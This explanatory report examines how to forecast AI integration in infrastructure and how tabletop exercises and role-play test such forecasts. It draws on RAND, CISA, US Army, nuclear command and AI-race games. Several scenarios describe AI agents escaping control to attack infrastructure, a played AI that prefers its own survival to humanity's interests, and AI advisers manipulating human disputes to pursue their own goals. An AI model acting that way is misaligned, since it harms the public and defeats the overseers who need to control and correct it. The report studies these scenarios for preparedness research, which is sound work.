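| Expected person-days without proper service, per year | 11,200 | 35,200 | 16,000 |

The number of operators doubles between the first two forecasts, but the expected loss triples because the supplier's software also accounts for more of the failures. Drills that let every operator return to manual control within a day would cut the loss by more than half without removing any AI. They might be cheaper than finding a second supplier, though even drills may be hard to arrange in a town with three operators.

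If the forecaster gives the first forecast a probability of 70% and the second 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 × 11,200 + 0.3 × 35,200, or 18,400 person-days a year. She should also calculate the expected loss for the same operators without AI, because conventional controllers and tired people fail too. Only the difference between the two losses is due to integration, and it could be negative.

An average doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Under wide integration, the common failure has a 0.006 chance of happening each year, or about once in 167 years, and would affect 800,000 people at once. A region can truck in water for 20,000 people but probably not for 800,000, so this figure should be reported alongside the average.

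Most of these inputs will be rough estimates for years. Beta is largely guesswork until suppliers disclose what their products have in common, and p will stay uncertain while operators keep their failures private. A waterworks can, however, measure the time to manual control by switching the AI off at a quiet time, with engineers standing by, and timing how long the night shift takes to get the pumps running by hand.

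## How are tabletop exercises on AI run, and what have they found?

Tabletop exercises let people talk through events that are too dangerous to stage, such as an enemy attack on a region's water pump controllers or the shutdown of all of them at once. In the best-documented exercises on AI, players have struggled to decide how to respond before they knew who had caused a crisis, and players acting as governments have tended to react late. The exercises have produced much less evidence about how deeply organisations will integrate AI, because the organisers usually decided that in advance.

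### The steps of an exercise

An exercise begins with a question more specific than "Are we ready for AI?", which is too vague to plan around. A water company could ask whether its night shift can return to manual control within four hours if the pump controller starts giving bad settings.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) lists four purposes of policy games, drawn from a review by Bartels. Some games draw out experts' ideas of how a problem works, some look for new options, and some judge the players' actions against a standard. Others change the conditions under which people decide, to see how their decisions change. The water company's exercise has a standard of four hours. A forecaster interested in depth would more often want to change the conditions, for example by running the same failure once with a controller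 that only recommends settings and once with one that acts alone.

The organisers then write a scenario that forces players to face the question. At the waterworks it might be 2 a.m., with pressure falling in one district and nothing unusual on the controller's screen. Organisers can save time by using a template, such as CISA's (2024) manual for defence manufacturers, which has blanks for the organisation's name and the date.

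Next they assign roles. The company's night supervisor should play herself, since the aim is to learn what she would do. In exercises about national crises, people often play someone more senior. A facilitator leads the discussion and may speak for outsiders such as the supplier. Software can also play a role. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame with NATO defence attachés in which an AI system played the opposing state in an Arctic crisis.

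In each turn, the facilitator describes the situation, the players discuss it and decide what to do, and the facilitator moves the clock forward and adds new events, which organisers call injects. At the waterworks, a hospital might report low pressure after half an hour, and the crew sent to open a valve might lose radio contact an hour later. The most useful injects take away something the players were relying on.

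Somebody also has to decide whether the players' actions work. In the simplest exercises this hardly matters, because the next event is the same whatever they do. In others the facilitator makes a judgement, rolls dice or compares the two sides' resources in a table. Large wargames may have a separate team of judges, called a white cell. If the water company has timed its night shift, the facilitator can use that time. Otherwise, a supervisor may claim that she needs only 30 minutes, and nobody at the table can check.

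A note-taker records what the players decided and, more importantly, what they argued about and what information they asked for. The organisers then write an after-action report. For a company, this should list each gap, who will fix it and by when. Researchers who run the same scenario with several groups can also compare the notes, which helps them distinguish a common difficulty from a concern that one talkative player kept raising.

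More detailed exercises take more time. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the shortest games take an hour or two, while full-scale wargames can last more than a week and take a year or longer to plan.

### Attacks on infrastructure and office systems

RAND's Robot Insurgency is the best-documented public exercise about AI and infrastructure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers, and the facilitator played the national security adviser. Players represented the interests of their assigned post but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it. The 50 players across the four runs were 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

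In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attackers used self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Similar attacks are being reported around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the government has confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. Their goals are unknown, and they are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

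The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected an AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could not easily mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruled out the right response a week later.

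Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Infrastructure operators can do the same. If the pumps at a waterworks behave oddly, staff can switch to manual control before they know whether the cause is an attacker, a bad update or the weather.

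All four groups wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they did not know which machines those were or whether the government could shut them down. Private companies own most of these machines, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, because a hacked machine might not respond to a command sent over the network. Two groups considered how the country might have introduced such switches before the crisis, and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

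The players had no good list of the infrastructure that most needed protection, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also needed to know which robots and automated controls were in use around the country. Without this information, it is hard to establish a baseline for a forecast, and officials in a crisis would be unable to choose between switching off one model of controller and switching off everything.

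In the second turn, every group concluded that much of the country's critical infrastructure might be impossible to repair quickly, and asked for backup systems in areas such as finance, food and health care. The players also said the government had neither a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems nor the means to carry one out. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from cutting off a single data centre to destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed the public's role without reaching agreement. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, but others feared people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

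RAND had told its note-takers to look for missing capabilities and plans, so the report's long list of them is not surprising. The number of groups that raised a point independently is better evidence. All four raised attribution, shutdowns, backups and a private channel to China. However, RAND made small changes to the scenario along the way, so the four runs were not exact repeats.

How often groups raised a point is also a poor guide to its importance. Only one group said that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks by the second turn. If that group was right, most of the other plans would fail, because they relied on officials being able to call companies and allies.

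Smith and colleagues suggest running the scenario again with players who can identify the attacker quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure. This would help show which investments change decisions. A government that can name the attacker within a day but cannot shut anything down may do no better than the players in the original runs.

CISA has run exercises on more ordinary incidents. It held the first on June 13, 2024, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes a four-hour, three-part session with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. In the scenario, hackers got past an AI agent that an organisation had customised to defend its email. It also covered AI-assisted phishing and attackers tricking an employee into downloading a harmful AI model.

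One early difficulty was vocabulary. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that an incident could mean a threat to an AI system or to another system that an AI had created. He wanted AI companies new to this work to agree on terms with the security companies CISA already knew. A waterworks that reports "an AI incident" might mean that its AI controller is failing or that hackers are using AI against it, and the two problems call for different help.

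The second exercise dealt more directly with infrastructure. Healthcare IT News' *CISA leads tabletop exercise focusing on hacked AI* reported that CISA planned to include weaknesses linked to integrators, the companies that connect AI to an operator's existing equipment. This was sensible because an integrator may understand the connection better than either the operator or the AI's developer. During the exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators that were putting AI into their operations tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

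CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025 and credits both exercises with refining it. The playbook, which is the main public result, covers what organisations should tell each other. It does not settle whether an operator could keep the water running while waiting for an answer. CISA has also published its scenarios, so a utility can adapt them and add that question.

### How much freedom to give AI in a conflict

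In the US Army's exercise, the players mainly had to decide what AI should do. On April 27, 2026, the Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for half a day, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Their companies included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, designed the event, which the Army calls AI TTX 2.0. An earlier exercise, in September 2025, led to an Army project to speed up its use of AI in the field, in budgeting and in supply.

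The 2026 scenario was a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027. An enemy repeatedly uses AI to attack the Army's networks, and adapts each attack to the defences faster than people can respond. The executives had to suggest existing AI tools that would help, and ways to protect a network that mixes new equipment with old.

Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes an exercise in which each executive offered ideas and then took questions from officers and officials. They did not simulate the battle, and the session gave no definitive answers. Its most important result was a question from Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, who asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation. After the session, Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, wanted a "risk acceptance continuum", a policy that would state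 how much risk the Army will accept from AI agents in different circumstances.

On the four-level scale, such a policy might make an agent wait for approval in peacetime and let it act alone during a heavy attack. One reason is that human reviewers may not be able to keep up during an attack. For example, a team might be able to review 30 proposed actions an hour, which is enough on a normal day. If an attack leads the agents to propose 600 an hour, 570 will still be waiting after the first hour. Clearing them would take another 19 hours even if no more arrived, and by then most would be useless.

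The drawback of giving agents more freedom when attacks increase is that an attacker can loosen the Army's control by launching many conspicuous attacks. The attacker could then feed the agents false signs of a break-in to get them to cut off the Army's own units. A workable policy would therefore need some limits that stay in place however heavy the attack, such as a ban on disconnecting certain systems without a person's approval.

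Under such a policy, the Army could also change how deeply AI is integrated overnight, without buying anything or adding new software. A forecaster who counted its unsupervised agents in peacetime would therefore underestimate how many it would have in a war. The written policy, if the Army publishes one, would be a better source than the count.

There are reasons to discount the executives' advice. Many of them sell the tools under discussion, and the scenario assumed that people would be too slow, which made a call for more automation likely. Eubank did say that none of the 19 points he noted was a product, but the Army plans to test some of the suggested tools in cycles of 30 to 90 days. The officials did not mention the Army's own agents failing in the scenario, although CrowdStrike's faulty update had shown in 2024 how much damage a defensive tool can do. Eubank told reporters that the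 Army was at a "very nascent stage" of learning to defend the AI it uses, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*.

One exercise compared different levels of AI integration in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, held it in Washington on April 10, 2025, with more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. The institute's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* sets out four imagined worlds, which differ in how far states have integrated AI into these systems and in how well international rules work.

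| World | AI in nuclear command | International rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Deep in warning and decision support, but with no say over target lists | Nearly all nuclear-armed states accept common limits |
| AI Arms Race | Deep, with software that updates target lists in real time | None |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Mostly logistics, maintenance and other support | Declarations and reporting that are hard to verify |
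| Asymmetric Instability | Deep in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea; cautious in the United States and China | No enforceable rules |

Groups considered how AI would affect warning, targeting and advice to leaders in each world. They also listed the eight to 10 decisions or events that would have to occur by 2030 for that world to come about. This method, called backcasting, can produce indicators for forecasters to track. For example, the AI Stability Zone requires a joint declaration started by the United States and China, so a forecaster can watch for negotiations.

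Among the four worlds, AI has a large role in both the AI Stability Zone and the AI Arms Race, so comparing them draws attention to what international rules might add. Comparing the AI Stability Zone with Human-Controlled Stability, where states also follow some common rules, shows more about the effect of deeper integration.

However, the designers had written much of the answer into the descriptions. Two of the worlds have "stability" in their names, and the designers explained in the text why they are fairly stable. The organisers also asked participants not to "fight the scenario". Players could explain why an arms race in nuclear AI would be dangerous, but they could not easily discover that it would be less dangerous than the designers thought. The institute's document contains the scenarios and questions but no findings, so it is most useful as a model for other exercises.

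In the Human-Controlled Stability scenario, states keep AI out of important decisions, but some people suspect that it has crept into intelligence filtering or cyber defence, where nobody has thought through its effects on those decisions. A commander could then choose freely among reports that software had already selected. This risk extends well beyond nuclear weapons. An exercise could test for it by asking players to trace the source of each piece of information they receive.

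### Games about the race to build advanced AI

Two other exercises involve AI far more capable than today's. They are mainly about who builds it first, but their rules and results are also relevant to how people treat AI under competitive pressure.

Intelligence Rising began as a free-form role-play at the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. In the version that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyse, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, without knowing what the others will do. The facilitator then works out the results of all the choices together. Dice rolls and each team's scores for money, military strength, cyber power and diplomatic influence help decide what succeeds.

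Teams advance along a chart of technologies by doing research. The chart ends with "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, whether it is safe usually depends partly on a dice roll. Teams can keep their research or policy actions secret, and many say one thing in public and do another in private.

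Three facilitators ran 43 of these games between September 2020 and July 2024. In most games the companies raced each other, and told governments how important safety was while neglecting it themselves. Companies usually sided with their own governments. In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched an attack near the end to stop the other from deploying its AI. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one team usually broke them. Cutting off computer chips from Taiwan slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

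Government players mostly reacted to problems that earlier AI products had caused. Some were still dealing with misinformation while companies were working towards automating large numbers of jobs. The designers deliberately wrote rules under which companies race ahead unless governments act early. The games therefore show that players often failed to act early enough under those rules, but they do not establish that real governments are slow.

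No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Ignorance probably doesn't explain this, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so. The structure of the game may explain part of it, because a team that waited in the last turn risked losing, and players don't have to live with the consequences of a game.

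These findings rest largely on memory. The facilitators filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games, and the same three people helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the analysis. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the facilitators exchanged lessons between games, so their impressions are not independent. A pattern that all three remember is probably real, but phrases such as "in most games" are too imprecise to turn into percentages.

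The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs an exercise based on *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing it with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another his chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months.

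Adler played the AI. He began by rolling dice to determine its values, because the organisers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. His AI was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. The other players made their own choices, while AI abilities grew at the pace set out in *AI 2027*.

Having a person play the AI has an advantage over using a fixed script, because a person can notice and exploit a gap in the other players' plans. The weakness, as Adler points out, is that he is not a superintelligence, and a real one could probably think of better plans. This is less of a problem in an exercise about the next few years, because someone who knows a particular pump controller can imitate its mistakes fairly well.

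The facilitator's judgement also limits these exercises. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a player who spent more than six hours in the AI Futures exercise regrets that its response to players' ideas depended on the facilitator's quick decisions. The player felt they had learned about as much from a different game that lasted an hour and a half.

Public evidence on the exercise's outcomes comes from individual players, so there is no count like the one for Intelligence Rising. The starting assumptions seem to matter a lot. One player reported that humans won easily in a version where a capable and worried US government led an international pause. In another version, the worried government was China's, which had less computing power and fewer allies to bargain with, and the AIs won easily. Two games are too few to show that switching the worried government caused the different endings.

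The same player reported that, once AI became capable enough, every important character needed AI advisers, and that the AIs used disputes between people to advance their own goals. The players had come to depend on AI through their own choices. The player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive, but people could plausibly come to depend on less capable AIs in the same way. A commander whose rival uses an AI adviser may feel unable to work without one, even if she does not trust it.

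### What the exercises hold fixed

| Exercise | What the organisers assume about integration | What the players can change |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Vehicles, robots, water and power are about as connected and vulnerable as today | Their advice to the president |
| CISA's first exercise | An AI agent already defends an organisation's email | How they respond and what they share |
| AI TTX 2.0 | The enemy already attacks with AI at high speed | Which defences to automate, and with how much human control |
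| Nuclear command exercise | Four fixed combinations of integration and rules | The explanation of how each world arose, and proposals for safeguards |
| Intelligence Rising | New applications affect society soon after teams develop them | Research, policy, treaties and the use of force |
| AI Futures exercise | AI abilities grow at the pace in *AI 2027* | The choices of governments, companies and the AI, including how far to rely on AI advice |

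Most of these exercises fix the level of integration, or the speed at which AI arrives, and then examine how people respond. This is reasonable when the question is how to handle a crisis. RAND's exercise lasted two hours, and its players could have spent all of that time debating how many robots Los Angeles would have in 2026. But forecasters cannot use the results to estimate the pace of integration. If the organisers assume that AI runs the water supply, the players' agreement that this is dangerous is not evidence that it will happen.

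The Army's exercise is the clearest exception, since it was about how much control to hand over. But the discussion covered only one organisation, the players had reasons to favour a quick handover, and nobody represented a unit that an agent had wrongly disconnected.

The choice of players also hides much of the process. Most participants either played presidents, ministers and chief executives, or were executives and officials appearing as themselves. But how deeply AI is built in often changes at much lower levels, when a supervisor stops checking recommendations that have been right for months, or a purchasing officer accepts an update with a new automatic mode. CISA's second exercise seems to have come closest to capturing these changes, because it included operators who were installing AI at the time.

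An exercise could instead let the players choose how to integrate AI. Managers from a water company might start in an imagined 2027 with enough money for two of four things: a controller that acts alone, regular manual drills, a second supplier, or repairs to old pipes. In the next turn, two night operators resign and nobody applies for their jobs. In the turn after that, the supplier's update goes wrong. Staff at a company that only let its controller make recommendations would have a tiring night, while a company that let it act alone and skipped the drills might lose water pressure across the town.

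The note-taker would record when each group gave the software control and why. If five groups of real managers all gave it control after the resignations, and none did so because the software had improved, a forecaster would have reason to look at staff vacancies in the water industry as well as the latest controllers.

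## Can a tabletop exercise test a forecast?

A tabletop exercise can test the reasoning behind a forecast, but it gives little evidence of how likely the predicted event is or when it will happen. Suppose a forecaster expects water companies to keep an AI pump controller running after a serious fault, because by then nobody will want to set the pumps by hand. If managers play through the fault and switch the controller off at once, she has reason to doubt her explanation. But she will not learn from the exercise how many companies will own such a controller by 2030.

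### What an exercise can and cannot test

Most forecasts of integration depend on a causal story. For example, a forecast might assume that an AI controller works well for a year, the staff stop practising manual control, a fault occurs, and the managers decide that returning to manual control would be riskier than keeping the controller on. Players in a tabletop exercise have to act on each step in turn, so they may notice a gap that the forecaster missed. A night supervisor might point out that the company's safety rules require manual control after any fault, so the managers couldn't choose to keep the controller on.

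An exercise can also show how informed people respond to a situation they have never faced, and which of their assumptions fails first. In RAND's exercise on attacks by AI agents, players soon found that they could not assume the government was able to shut down dangerous machines.

The organisers make the fault happen in every run, whether its real chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand, so a tabletop exercise cannot help to estimate that chance. It is also of little use for forecasting the pace of adoption, because the organisers choose the dates. Players may know how long a safety review takes, but a forecaster could ask them that without running an exercise.

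Taking part in an exercise may even make people's estimates worse. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people who imagine an event in detail tend to judge it more likely. A manager who has spent an afternoon responding to simulated pump failures may then overestimate how often pumps fail.

### Does role-play predict decisions?

The best evidence that role-play can predict what people will decide comes from experiments based on real conflicts. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' pay dispute and a steel company's argument over new plants. Some people read about a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list, as did game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. Other participants, mostly university students, each played one character, met the others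 and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour.

The role-players' decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. Game theorists were right 37% of the time and the unaided readers 28%. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and left out one of the original six. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight.

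| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided novices | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
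| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players beat the game theorists on all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 0.5^8, or one in 256. A single role-play was wrong 38% of the time, but the most common decision across several role-plays of the same conflict was right for seven of the eight conflicts. This is a good reason to run an exercise with several groups.

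Comparisons between role-play and expert judgment are less clear than they look. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) reports a score of 56% for role-play and 16% for "unaided expert opinions". But Green, who took most of his unaided forecasts from earlier research of the same kind, says those judges had no special knowledge. Conflict experts using no formal method have been right about one time in three. Forecasters who systematically compared each conflict with similar past ones reached 45%, which is encouraging for reference classes but still below role-play.

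Interaction between players seems to matter. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) found that imagining each side's position did little to improve forecasts, whereas novices who acted out nine conflicts together were right 60% of the time. An exercise for the managers of a waterworks would therefore need someone to play their supplier and bargain with them, rather than a facilitator who asks them what the supplier would do.

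Green also describes a case from 1999, when the New Zealand government was about to split up a large electricity generator. A competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies in simulated trading. The executives ignored how they had behaved in the simulations because it was so far from what they believed would happen. One of the company's managers later said the exercise "had already foretold the future". This is one man's recollection, and companies whose exercises misled them may be less keen to talk about it.

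### Did the choice of conflicts favour role-play?

Ido Erev and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better than the ones in the 2002 study. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that such concerns did not threaten his conclusion. He then tested their suggestion by choosing the three new conflicts from types that game theorists had tried to predict. The critics were partly right, because the game theorists scored 39% on these conflicts, compared with 26% on the five older ones, but the role-players scored 63%.

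Green dropped a conflict in which a drug company's board decided what to do about a dangerous product, because nobody played the company's opponents and so there was no real interaction. It was the only conflict on which game theorists did better than role-players, with 84% right against 76%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, had also excluded it, and argued that biases in the study's design favoured game theory. Armstrong was hardly a neutral judge, since four of the six conflicts came from his own research on role-play. However, including the drug company conflict only changes the averages to 63% for role-players and 37% for game theorists, so leaving it out does not explain the gap.

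Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. Green concedes that eight conflicts is a small sample, that he may have favoured conflicts with plenty of available information, and that the game theorists seem not to have built formal models. Participants also chose from a list of three to six possible decisions. In six of the eight cases, the list was written after the conflict was over, so one option was known to be right or nearly right. A forecaster who writes the list in advance may leave out what actually happens.

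All eight conflicts involved a few parties with opposed interests and a decision to make. The results therefore support using role-play to predict whether a union will accept a controller that replaces the night shift. They provide much less evidence about how quickly a thousand waterworks will buy one, because that depends on many separate decisions, budgets and deliveries over several years.

### Built-in answers and helpful players

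The designers of an exercise often determine its result when they write the scenario, as in the exercise on nuclear command. They can reduce this problem by publishing their rules and asking someone who disagrees with the forecast to write a rival scenario.

Results are also harder to interpret when scenarios differ in several ways at once. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding and Dickson, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025) describes games in which US policymakers faced deadly cyberattacks. In one scenario, an attack on the Hoover Dam kills thousands of people, and intelligence agencies are confident that Iran is responsible. In another, the agencies suspect China but have low confidence. Players gave mixed answers when researchers asked whether the country was at war. It is hard to tell how much the number of deaths, the certainty about the attacker or the attacker's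 strength influenced them. The report acknowledges that the set of games was limited, and the researchers want to run more games that isolate each variable.

Players may also follow the facilitator's lead. If she sounds surprised when a group wants to switch off the AI, the group may change its mind. Organisers can write down the consequences of likely actions beforehand and use facilitators who do not know what the forecast predicts. They can also give players more freedom. In Green's experiments, the role-players arranged their own meetings and improvised within their roles, so he had little opportunity to steer them. None of this helps much if the players share the organisers' beliefs, so it also helps to invite people who expect the forecast to be wrong.

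### How much four matching runs can prove

Most exercises run only a few times, and agreement between a few groups is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose all four groups in an exercise decide to shut down the machines. If only 47% of similar groups would do so, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.47^4) that all four did. Four matching runs therefore give a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 47% on the true rate. For n matching runs, the bound is 0.05^(1/n).

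| Runs, all with the same outcome | Lowest true rate the runs allow |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |

The calculation counts groups rather than players because one forceful player can persuade everyone else at the table. RAND's exercise had 50 players but only four groups. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and the groups are typical, so the real uncertainty is usually larger than calculated.

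One reply is to run more games, which makes rates more precise but cannot correct a scenario that misleads every group in the same way. In a discussion published by the Atlantic Council (2020), one researcher described a team that had repeated experimental games on cyber operations and nuclear stability with about 480 participants.

A small sample can also be enough to test a forecast that makes a sweeping claim. If a forecaster believes that no manager would ever switch off a working controller, one group of real managers who do so for a good reason would be strong evidence against that belief. However, four groups are too few to estimate how often managers would do it.

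### An exercise joined to a survey

Another way to get more data is to give many more people the same choices. Atalan and Jensen did this for CSIS in 2024, in *Eroding Trust in Government*. In six online groups, 55 experts played a game called Shadow Table. Each expert advised a hostile state, and then a non-state group, on how to undermine that year's US presidential election by attacking public services. They divided limited resources among three targets: smaller businesses, science and technology, and basic needs such as food aid. They also split their effort between deepfakes, brief disruptions, spying and more destructive attacks. Without telling the players, the organisers randomly assigned them to groups that faced different government responses.

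The team then turned the game into a survey of more than 1,000 people across the United States. Experts most often preferred to attack basic needs, which was also the first choice of 49% of the public. Most experts (57%) chose Russia as the most likely attacker, while 47% of the public chose China.

The agreement on targets does not show that the forecast is accurate, because both groups chose from the same three targets, none of which was a power station or a military network. The study's main forecasts, such as that attackers will hold societies hostage by disrupting food and medical aid, have no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score them even though the election has passed.

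Atalan and Jensen also gave a language model the transcripts of the exercises, along with more than 300 documents, and had it write a scenario. They note that the scenario is consistent with what the players said, which is to be expected because the model had the transcripts. Their most useful ideas for a forecaster are random assignment and recording choices as numbers. They could also have asked each expert for a probability and a date, which would have added only a few minutes.

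### AI systems as players

An AI player could make repeated runs much cheaper, since it can play at any hour without rest. The National Security Institute at George Mason University tried one in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, played Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform near Svalbard, inside the zone where Norway controls the resources. The AI's instructions gave different weights to Russian institutions and penalised moves that risked escalation.

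The AI could put pressure on the human players. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The NATO players then disagreed about whether to continue.

Experts on Russia who reviewed the game found the AI too logical and measured for the Kremlin. It never made a nuclear threat or acted disproportionately. The institute says this is partly because its instructions to the AI penalised escalation. In Payne's simulated crises, other language models used nuclear weapons in most games. The setup and the choice of model may therefore affect an AI player's behaviour more than anything it has learned about a particular country.

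It also made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and it justified a "safety zone" with a treaty that does not provide for such zones. The Latvian attaché caught the treaty error during play, but players who knew less might have planned as if the treaty allowed the zone.

The institute wants future AI players to take more risks after a humiliation and to follow a profile of the country's leader. These changes would probably make the AI behave more as the experts expect, but the exercise would then be less useful as a test because the experts' beliefs about Russia would largely determine the result. The institute acknowledges that checking the accuracy of an AI adversary is "inherently difficult".

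Green's experiments suggest one way to check it: having AI systems play both sides of past conflicts and counting how often they reach the real decision. He excluded forecasts from people who had identified the conflict, but a language model may have been trained on accounts of the outcome without giving any sign of it. A fair test would need conflicts that ended after the model's training, or private ones that nobody wrote about.

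A thousand runs with one AI model would not solve the small-sample problem either, because they would give a precise estimate only of how that model behaves with those instructions. Managers or ministers might behave very differently. For now, AI players are probably most useful in rehearsals, where they can reveal a broken rule or an impossible deadline before the human players arrive.

### A design that could prove a forecaster wrong

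Suppose the forecaster gives a 70% chance that a water company whose AI controller runs the pumps without an operator will keep using it that way after a serious fault. She attributes this to the depth of integration. She thinks managers find it hard to take back control once they have given it up, but would easily drop software that only recommends settings.

To test this, she recruits 64 people from water companies and randomly divides them into 16 groups of four. The controller acts alone in eight groups and only recommends settings in the other eight. Everything else is the same, including the staff, the fault and the time needed to return to manual control, which she takes from a real drill. Domestic Preparedness has described a similar "dual-world" exercise, in which two nearly identical groups face the same scenario with different resources.

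By keeping everything else the same, this design separates deep integration from the loss of manual skills, though the two often come together at real companies. If the groups behave alike, depth alone may make little difference, but lost skills could still keep a company dependent on AI. She could test that with more groups whose staff have not practised for two years.

The players must be free to override, limit or remove the controller in any turn. Otherwise the exercise would build in the dependence it is meant to test. Each choice also needs a realistic downside, such as four hours of low pressure in one district if the players switch to manual control.

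Before the first session, the forecaster writes down what results would count against her forecast. Her main measure is whether the controller still has its original role at the end. She will lower her 70% estimate if three or fewer of the eight groups with an independent controller keep it in that role. If the true rate is 70%, a result that low would occur about 6% of the time. If the true rate is only 30%, it would occur about 81% of the time, so the test would probably expose a forecast that far off, but it could miss it.

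She also needs to set a threshold for her claim about depth before she sees the results. Suppose six groups keep the controller that acts alone and two keep the one that only recommends. If depth had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 7% of the time. With seven groups against one, the figure would be about 0.5%. If she sets the threshold afterwards, she will be tempted to accept six against two because the gap looks large.

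Even a clear result would apply only to what managers do in an exercise, where mistakes have no real consequences, so the forecaster should change her estimate by less than she would if managers had acted the same way in real operations.

### Scoring the estimates against events

The exercise can also produce forecasts that events will later confirm or refute. Before it starts, each participant privately writes down probabilities for several real events, and does so again afterwards. When the dates arrive, the organisers compare the two sets using the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

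B = (1/n) × Σ(p − o)²

Here n is the number of questions, p is the probability given to "yes", and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Brier's original version also counts the error on "no", which doubles every score, so scores from the two versions can't be compared directly.

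The table gives an invented example for one participant, with each question ending on December 31, 2028.

| Event | Before | After | Outcome | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her company buys a controller that recommends settings | 60% | 75% | Yes | 0.160 | 0.063 |
| Her company holds two manual-control drills during 2028 | 70% | 40% | No | 0.490 | 0.160 |
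| A neighbouring company lets a controller act alone | 30% | 45% | No | 0.090 | 0.203 |
| The regulator requires a manual backup | 20% | 25% | No | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | | 0.195 | 0.122 |

Her score improved, mostly because she saw during the exercise how easily her colleagues postpone drills. Her estimate for the neighbouring company got worse, perhaps because she had just spent hours imagining a controller that acts alone. An average alone would hide this difference, so the organisers should also report separate scores for questions about people's behaviour and questions about the spread of the technology.

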